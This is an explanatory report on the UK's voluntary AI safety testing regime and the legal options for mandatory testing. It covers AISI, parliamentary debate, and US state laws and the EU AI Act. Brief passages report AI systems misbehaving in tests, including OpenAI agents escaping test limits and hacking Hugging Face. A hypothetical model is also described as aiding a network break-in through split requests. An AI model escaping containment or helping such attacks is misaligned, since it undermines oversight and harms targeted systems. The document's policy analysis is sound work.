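# Statutory safety testing of general-purpose AI models in the United Kingdom

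## Where UK law stands on testing AI models

Safety testing of an AI model means examining, usually before release, whether the model can do dangerous things (such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network) and whether its safeguards hold. In the United Kingdom, such testing is voluntary as of early December 2026. No Act of Parliament requires a company that trains a general-purpose AI model to test it for safety or to give it to anyone else for testing. The main public tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), works by agreement with the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wrote in its report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

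Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) inquiry in February that data protection, equality and online safety law apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In most of these regimes, he said, the regulator checks compliance after release. When a member asked which regulators could block an AI system beforehand, the example he thought of was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions. He also mentioned a distinct criminal liability for developers over models that can create child sexual abuse material. Neither creates a duty to test a general-purpose model for safety. (Members and witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct the transcript of this evidence.)

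### Models, companies and the institute

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. Companies can build it into many applications. Examples include the GPT, Claude and Gemini series. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so one can fall well behind within a year. *The AI Safety Summit*, Mewies and Jackson's law-firm account of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, notes that the discussions there also counted some narrower systems as "frontier AI" if they had the potential to do harm.

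There are often three organisations between a model and the person it affects. Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model and controls its release. The application provider is the software firm that built the program on that model. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the program in its own work. One company can have more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and also sells a chatbot that runs on it.

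The division matters because British regulation of AI falls mostly on application providers and deployers. A sector regulator, which oversees one field or one kind of harm, can ask whether the letter-writing program is safe in a hospital. It has much less reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger write malicious code, although a weakness in the model can turn up in every product built on it. A safety evaluation of a model is a structured test of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer makes the model available outside the company.

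The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the government founded in November 2023, tests AI models for the government. It is not a regulator and has no power to demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and calls it the largest government team in the world devoted to AI safety and security research. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page. According to the Associated Press (2026), its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it also works with the national security agencies.

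### What binds and what does not

Proposals for AI testing have reached Parliament in several forms, and the forms differ greatly in force.

The AI clause that the government tabled in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is still an amendment, a proposed change to the bill's text, and has no legal effect until the bill containing it becomes an Act. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) is about this clause. Ministers' own amendments normally succeed, while most from other members fail. A government bill is a draft Act that a minister introduces. The government's majority usually carries it through the Commons, but it becomes law only when both Houses have agreed the text and the King has assented. Even then, many of its sections may not take effect until ministers bring them into force.

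The Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an MP or peer outside the government. According to Mondaq's legal overview of September 2026, such bills rarely become law and often serve to pressure ministers.

Secondary legislation consists of detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. Parliament can reject these rules but can almost never amend them. Ministers could not introduce a general testing duty through secondary legislation until an Act gave them the power to do so.

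Two select committee reports in the autumn of 2026 called for legislation on AI. Select committees, made up of MPs or peers, take evidence and make non-binding recommendations. By convention, the government replies within about two months.

The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament and lists the bills the government plans. A bill left off the list is unlikely to be introduced in that session, but ministers can still introduce it or add its provisions as clauses to a bill already in progress.

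### From Bletchley to the 2026 King's Speech

The voluntary system dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a declaration that created no legal duties. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023) reported that it encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, and listed tools for safety testing among the things governments should support. According to PoliticsHome, the leading AI companies at the summit separately agreed that government should have a role in testing frontier models.

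Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, to play that role. Mewies and Jackson recorded at the time that the government had no plans for specific AI legislation or a single AI regulator, and preferred to let existing regulators fit their rules to each sector. Sunak later told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". His solution was to have a skilled public body examine them with their agreement.

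Pressure for something firmer began within three months. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, which are general-purpose models that work mainly with text. Its main complaint, as SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarised it, was that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and needed to give more weight to opportunities and near-term risks. But the committee also supported mandatory safety tests, as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported.

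In the same month, Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, proposed replacing the voluntary arrangement with a statutory code that would require developers to disclose their test data to the government. Unless the code also specified which tests developers must run, a company that did little testing would have little to disclose.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election was broader and vaguer. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). That sentence did not mention testing. Labour won, Kyle became technology secretary, and the new government's first King's Speech softened the promise further, saying ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful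 models.

The legislation did not come. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a critic's opinion article from spring 2026, describes talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and then of a consultation in late 2025, neither of which had appeared. The LabourList writer, a supporter of the government, attributed the delay to "competing priorities".

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, a change that gave it no new powers. In a letter to a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Narayan, who took office later that year and said his information was second-hand, gave the Joint Committee on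 Human Rights much the same account and added that the new name had probably helped with recruitment.

By October 2025 the government's position was settled. When an MP asked it to assess how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect the level of public risk, Narayan began the written answer by stating that AISI evaluates models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. A week later, in a Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, Narayan listed what the government was doing instead: building expertise in AISI, developing a private industry of AI assurance (firms that check AI systems for a fee), and regulating "at the point of use". According to Mondaq's overview, the next King's Speech is expected in late 2027 at the earliest.

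### The government's reasons

Ministers have argued that regulation is bad for business, but this is not their main defence of the voluntary system. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports the government's view that regulating AI by its uses leaves room for innovation while existing regulators watch the risks in their own fields. The case Narayan made to two committees in 2026 included more arguments.

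In February, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI is general-purpose, in the way that statistical methods are, and that government regulates best when it can name a particular harm. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, told him that powerful medicines need approval before sale and AI does not. He replied that AI is much more like the internet than like a medicine. He said Britain had added the ability to study models before release through AISI, alongside enforcement afterwards, and called the combination "an appropriate starting position".

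At the 8 July 2026 session of the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models. Narayan answered that legislation was secondary to the outcome he wanted, which was for Britain to be about the best place in the world for checking models before deployment. He said that, to his knowledge, no country, at least outside the United States, had used a statute to obtain access to models before deployment. He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

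He attributed the second fact to what he called state capacity. Nothing compelled the developers to cooperate, and he said they were not incorporated in Britain and had not trained their models there. In his account, they cooperated because AISI's staff were good enough to be useful to them. He argued that any switch to another mechanism had to be judged by whether it would preserve that cooperation.

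Narayan also doubted how much control a statute could provide. Chinese developers release very capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and no later order can recall, and he said Britain had "no statutory ambit" over them. When Maynard observed that the UK could not stop the release of American models either, the minister agreed. He concluded that the country should put more effort into withstanding AI-enabled attacks, since it could not count on containing every dangerous model.

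This is a reasonable case for caution, but a much weaker one against any statute. Narayan said only that the risk of driving developers away should be taken into account. He did not say that a legal duty would drive them away, and he offered no evidence that it would. The point about Chinese open-weight models shows that a testing duty would address only part of the danger, which is true of most safety law. When he described Britain's access as a "very tenuous ability", he meant that ministers should be careful with it. A supporter of legislation can take the same words as a reason to secure that access in law before a company changes its mind.

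The argument rests on results, so it depends on those results continuing. In February, Narayan saw no reason to think that AISI's design needed reform to improve its access. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI has since regained early access to major American models.

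In September, Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, suggested that the government also wanted to stay in step with the United States, partly because of AISI's special access to American models. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports his remarks, which he made while urging Britain to sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries had backed the declaration, but Britain had not signed it. Jones thought Britain could sign and then help to broker terms with Washington.

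### A change of government and a change of tone

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the week of 20 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). He reorganised the departments and gave AI a higher place in them. Narayan, until then a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began to attend Cabinet, with a post split between the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a scientist and former government adviser, joined the prime minister's office. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* lists the taskforce's work as economic growth, public services and opportunity around the country, but not safety testing.

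In August, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had misbehaved during testing, Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary framework stopped protecting the public. This went little further than his evidence in July, when he said he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point, and he gave no test for deciding when the voluntary framework had failed. IBTimes UK nevertheless treated his August statement as one of the clearest signs yet that the government might legislate.

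Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements. Burnham, who was due to meet Donald Trump at the United Nations later that month, spoke of finding a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and taking AI's benefits with no further guardrails.

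Narayan went further in a speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She was right about the measures ITPro lists, since ministers would look at stronger legal protections and at ways to identify and report serious incidents, but had not committed to any of them.

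The strongest statement so far came on 30 November 2026, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), opens with a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier, which he said had been carried out with the help of AI tools. He then read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew whether this would lead to AI that improves itself without human involvement. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he quoted AISI as believing, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to UA.News' *British PM to create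 AI committee*, AISI also wrote that no reliable evidence shows existing safety methods to be enough for much more powerful systems.

Burnham proposed four safeguards, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set them out the next day. People should be able to make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is used for good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also announced an AI cabinet committee with himself as chair.

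Independent checking is the safeguard closest to a testing duty, but its wording would let an expert check how a company manages risk by reading its documents, without testing the model. The text also doesn't say whether a developer could refuse the check or whether it must happen before release. In the same announcement, the prime minister "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which is consistent with the existing voluntary system. So is the Budget's additional £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

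The safeguards are in any case aimed first at other governments. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a leaders' summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would need the agreement of the United States. According to the Associated Press, the US president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even a signed compact would not by itself put a duty on any developer in Britain, because international agreements change domestic law only when Parliament legislates.

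Commentators have read the evidence as a real change of mind. The Financial Times, cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, observed that AI had looked like a largely peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office. Some steps should follow quickly. King Charles was due to host a session on AI principles on Friday 4 December, the government promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December, and AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. In the announcement after the hearing, the only legislation Downing Street promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with a further amendment that commits ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover the government's own services.

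## The kinds of legal duty to test

A promise to put AI testing into law could mean any of six things. The law could permit tests that would otherwise be crimes. It could require developers to disclose any tests they have done, or require them to test. It could require them to hire an independent auditor or give the model to a state tester. It could also forbid release until an official has approved the model. These options are ordered from weakest to strongest only by how much of the decision they take away from the developer. A stronger law does not always leave the public, or even the state, better informed.

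Most statutes combine several of these duties. Separating them is still useful because each gives a different task to a different person, and a developer breaches each in a different way.

### Permission to test

British law already contains one provision on testing AI models, but it does not require anyone to test. It addresses a legal risk that developers faced when they tested their models. Making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime even if the images are computer-generated, so a developer that prompted its own model for such an image to check its safeguards risked committing the offence. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written for Parliament, described companies as legally blocked from such tests or at significant legal risk if they tried. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies relied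 instead on indirect methods that worked poorly.

In November 2025 the government tabled an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to remove the obstacle. The bill already had a power that applied only to tools for generating child abuse images. The amendment extended it to AI models and other technology generally, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook* (2026), and the provision is now sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

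Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they do not by themselves make any test lawful. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that would give a defence to people the Secretary of State authorises. During the Lords debate in November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards". AISI was to help the Home Office design these safeguards to keep illegal images from leaking and to protect the researchers who have to look at them.

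Section 111 covers testing whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, and testing whether it can be used that way. The second kind is the relevant one for a general-purpose model, which is not built for that purpose. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, require a fee for it, and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions.

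An authorised tester can therefore break this law by breaching the conditions, and anyone who tests without authorisation faces the original offences with no defence. A developer that never tests does not break it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities. It also warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, because offenders go on adapting models afterwards, especially open-weight models that they run on their own computers.

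The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. This is probably the developer liability that Narayan mentioned to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, though it is narrower than his remark suggested. According to the factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) page, the offence will not criminalise AI developers because it targets offenders who optimise a model to produce abuse images. A general-purpose model that a determined user can trick into producing such an image has not been optimised for that purpose. A July 2026 copy of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026), which contains the offence for England and Wales, still marked it as not in force.

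### Disclosure

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is the model for laws of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis for the California Legislature called the approach "very light-touch".

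New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Mondaq reported in April 2026 would take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois was third, with SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, illustrates the shared template. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the "system card" that companies commonly publish with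 a new model, so a company that already writes a thorough card has little extra to do. Giving somebody the model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can use outside testers without triggering the report.

A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish what the law requires, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. If its published framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, that promise becomes a legal duty.

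However, the company writes the framework that it promises to follow. SB 315 lists the subjects a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and how the developer assesses them, but it sets no threshold and names no test. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one. Peter Kyle's 2024 plan for a statutory code on test data had a similar weakness.

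### A duty to test

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. They must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing as part of the evaluation, deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber-attack.

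These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer that runs no evaluation plainly breaches Article 55. A poor evaluation is also a breach, but this is much harder to prove because someone has to establish what the state of the art was at the time. The EU has tried to settle part of this question with a code of practice that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 requires a developer that finds a serious risk to reduce it, but does not set a level of risk above which the model must not be released.

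Under Article 55, developers need not publish their test results. The results go into technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can ask to see. The public may therefore learn more about testing from California's law, even though it is weaker, but large developers tend to publish much the same documents everywhere.

### Independent audit

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first law in the United States to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside firm each year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and reports. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the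 duty begins.

To keep the auditor independent, the act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor's fee but cannot make it depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor must also have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises, without copying it or taking notes.

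The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If those officials ask for the report, the act again entitles them to a redacted version.

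An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations, but the act does not require the auditor to run the model. The auditor can find out whether the company carried out the tests it promised in its framework. A company that promised only one feeble test can therefore run it and receive a clean report. Auditing makes a company's statements more believable without raising the standard they describe. The independent checking that Burnham proposed could have the same limitation.

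A large developer breaches SB 315 if it fails to have the audit done or ignores its own framework. A critical audit report is not in itself a breach, but it might be strong evidence that the developer ignored its framework. Even so, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) rightly describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other states' laws. Under a pure disclosure law, an official who suspects that a company's report is untrue has to start an investigation, whereas in Illinois an auditor will already have examined the underlying documents.

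### Submission to a state tester

A submission duty would require a developer to give its model to a public body for testing by a set date. The developer would be in breach if it refused, missed the date, or supplied a different version from the one it later released. The public body would report its findings but would have no power to block the model's release.

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a general duty to submit frontier models to a state safety tester before release. Narayan made a similar claim in July but excluded the United States, which is less of an exception than his wording implied. ITPro reported in August that the United States could test AI under existing military rules, but that the White House was trying to persuade companies to submit their models for security tests, under safeguards that would probably remain voluntary.

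Two foreign laws come close to requiring developers to submit models for government testing. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model and demand access to it if documents have failed to show whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The power applies only in those cases, so most models may never be evaluated. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if a public-facing service could shape public opinion. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models as part of this process. This could fairly be called compulsory submission, although much of the questioning concerned political content and the rules cover services offered to the public, not frontier models as such.

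In Britain, AISI already does much of what a statutory tester would do. A legal duty would make a difference when a company refused to submit a model. When Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI in September, it broke no law. A submission duty would have made that decision a breach, and AISI would not have had to depend on the company changing its mind.

### Approval before release

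The strongest kind of law prohibits a developer from releasing a model without an official's prior permission or outside the terms of that permission. Medicines are regulated this way, as Baroness Chakrabarti reminded Narayan. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same approach to a use of AI, self-driving vehicles in Great Britain.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle for self-driving use only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and conditions for which the manufacturer designed the self-driving feature. Ministers must prepare a statement of safety principles for judging this, aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company remains responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and ministers can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes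 it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

The Act requires approval for a way of using the car. A manufacturer can sell a car with similar software as driver assistance under the ordinary vehicle rules, in which case the person at the wheel remains the driver in law. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. In June 2025, the government announced a target of having the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027, more than three years after the Act passed.

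An approval law would be harder to write for general-purpose models than for self-driving cars. Officials can watch a self-driving car do its one job, and millions of people drive well enough to provide a benchmark. There is no agreed equivalent of the careful and competent driver for a model that both writes software and answers medical questions.

### One model on release day

Suppose a company is about to release Kestrel, a model that generates text, code and images. The company does only what the law requires, apart from one routine test it would run anyway. That test shows that Kestrel gives little help with biological weapons. Nobody has noticed that Kestrel will help plan a break-in to a computer network if the user splits the request into ten harmless-looking questions, and nobody knows whether a user could get it to make child abuse images. The table applies each kind of law to this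 case separately.

| The only law in force | What the developer knows | What the state knows | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | The biology result, and the image result if it obtained authorisation and ran the test | Whom it has authorised, and anything the conditions make testers report | Whatever the company chooses to announce |
| Disclosure | The biology result | The same as the public | A summary of the biology result, and whether outsiders took part |
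| Duty to test | The biology result and, if the testers were thorough, the network weakness | The test records, if it asks for them | Possibly nothing |
| Independent audit | The biology result, and an auditor's view of its procedures | The redacted report of the last audit | The same redacted report |
| Submission | The biology result, and anything the state tester tells it | Its own findings, from using the model | Whatever the tester publishes |
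| Approval | Everything it had to prove to get permission | The evidence in the application | That an official approved the model |

The disclosure law does not uncover the network weakness, because the company did not look for it and so has nothing to report. An expert reading the transparency report might notice that this kind of test is missing and ask about it. That is a real benefit, but it depends on someone outside the company being alert.

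The audit provides less assurance on release day than its place in the order suggests. SB 315 requires an audit every year, but a company can release a model without waiting for one. If the auditor reports in March and Kestrel comes out in October, the latest report covers the company's conduct before Kestrel existed. The next report may reveal that the company cut corners, but only five months after release. An audit law could avoid this by requiring a new audit for each major release, though this would cost more.

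Submission gives the state its best chance of finding the weakness independently, provided that the testers have enough time and skill, though they may still miss it. If they find it, the company can release Kestrel anyway, and the public will hear about the danger only if the law lets the tester publish. But publishing a detailed description of the ten questions would help criminals.

The effect of an approval requirement depends heavily on what the application must contain. An official who relies on the company's own test records could approve Kestrel without learning of the network weakness, and would then know less about the model than a state tester who had used it but had no veto. The public would still have some reason to take the approval as a sign that the model was safe.

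A legislator would probably want to combine duties. For example, adding disclosure to a duty to test would give the public a summary of the results, which Article 55 allows developers to keep unpublished. SB 315 already combines disclosure with auditing. It also requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency, but not the public, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months.

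### The burden on developers

The main objection to the stronger duties is that they would protect the largest companies and slow down everyone else. Much of the cost of an audit or an approval is fixed. A company with billions in revenue can absorb it, while a new entrant may have to choose between hiring compliance staff and hiring engineers. Developers also replace their models within months, so waiting a few weeks for official approval would take up a noticeable share of a model's useful life. Because Britain is a small part of the world market, a developer facing a delay there could release elsewhere first, which would leave British companies and hospitals working with older models than their competitors.

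The argument is plausible, but the figures to test it are missing. Audits remained "contentious among some industry groups" when the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The act does not estimate the cost of an audit, and the first compulsory audits are not due until 2028.

AISI's budget allows a very rough guess at the cost of state testing. If the institute had spent about $80 million in each of its first two years, the Associated Press's rough figure, and had done nothing but test its 30 or so models, testing each one would have cost a little over $5 million. The institute's true cost per model should be well below that, because it also does research. The estimate excludes the developer's staff time and any losses from waiting.

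Supporters of legislation reply that the law can confine these duties to a few developers. The Illinois audit applies only to companies that have trained a model above a very high compute threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. For such a company, $5 million is less than one per cent of that revenue. Neither start-ups nor firms that build software on somebody else's model pay for the audit. California's experience suggests that narrowing a bill can also help it become law. Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the much narrower SB 53 a year later. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as protecting the public while leaving room for innovation.

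This is a good answer for new entrants, but it has a drawback. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

The small number of companies under the duty is a much weaker answer to objections made on behalf of the businesses and public services that use AI. If the law delays one of the handful of leading models, everyone in Britain who builds on that model waits. The seriousness of this problem depends on the kind of duty. A transparency report published on release day delays nothing, and neither does an annual audit. A duty to submit a model for testing causes a delay only if the law makes release wait for the result. A duty to obtain approval always makes release wait, so the argument that regulation slows AI adoption is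 strongest there.

Some of the remaining cost comes from doing similar work for several governments. SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that Illinois has recognised as equivalent and that includes an equivalent audit. A British law could likewise accept evaluations a developer has already carried out under Article 55, as long as British officials could see the results.

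## Which models and developers would be covered

Illinois limits its audit to a few companies by setting high thresholds for computing power and revenue. A British Act would need its own way to define which models and developers it covers. It could set thresholds for training computation, model capabilities or developer size, or it could let a minister or regulator name the models and companies.

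The California statute archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that is to work out, and whether anyone outside the company can check the answer. These questions are useful for assessing any definition of which models and developers a law covers.

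### Training compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

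Developers of text models usually estimate training compute with the formula C ≈ 6ND. N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model used to process each piece of text. D is the number of training tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The 6 combines about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

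Take Kestrel, the invented model from the release-day example, and give it 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kestrel is therefore 10 per cent below the EU threshold and far below California's. Training it on about 3.3 trillion more tokens would bring it to the EU threshold.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, but with total rather than active parameters. They apply it to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Kestrel had 500 billion parameters and used 50 billion per token, a calculation based on the total would overstate its compute tenfold.

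The guidelines also accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30 per cent. Kestrel's true figure could then be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, so its developer could honestly report a number below the threshold for a model that was above it. Officials could check the estimate against hardware records, because the guidelines allow a calculation from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. With the guidelines' example figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, training Kestrel would take 10,000 chips about three weeks.

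Compute is a good measure when judged against California's questions. A developer has to book chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. The EU relies on this by requiring the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and the developer may learn this before training starts.

Compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Both laws count this computation. If Kestrel's developer used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for it, the model would exceed the EU threshold. But the count treats every operation alike, although computation used to practise programming may improve a model's programming far more than the same amount used to train it on web pages. The research group Epoch AI estimated in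 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker OpenAI model. A threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker one. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again in the next generation, so compute may still identify the most capable models over several years, even if it is a poor way to rank models released close together.

Distillation further weakens the link between training computation and ability. A developer trains a large "parent" model and then teaches a smaller one to imitate it. The Commission's guidelines leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's total, but count the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent, keep it in-house, and sell a much smaller model that has learned many of the parent's abilities but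 falls below every threshold.

Neither law counts computation used after training. The same model can be more dangerous in the hands of a user with a large budget, who can run it for longer on a hard question or have it make a hundred attempts and keep the best.

For these reasons, the European Commission's *Recital 111* says the threshold should change over time and that capability benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51 lets the Commission make those changes, while California's department can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature. A British Act could set the threshold in secondary legislation, which would let ministers change it within months, but would also let them change it to spare a favoured company.

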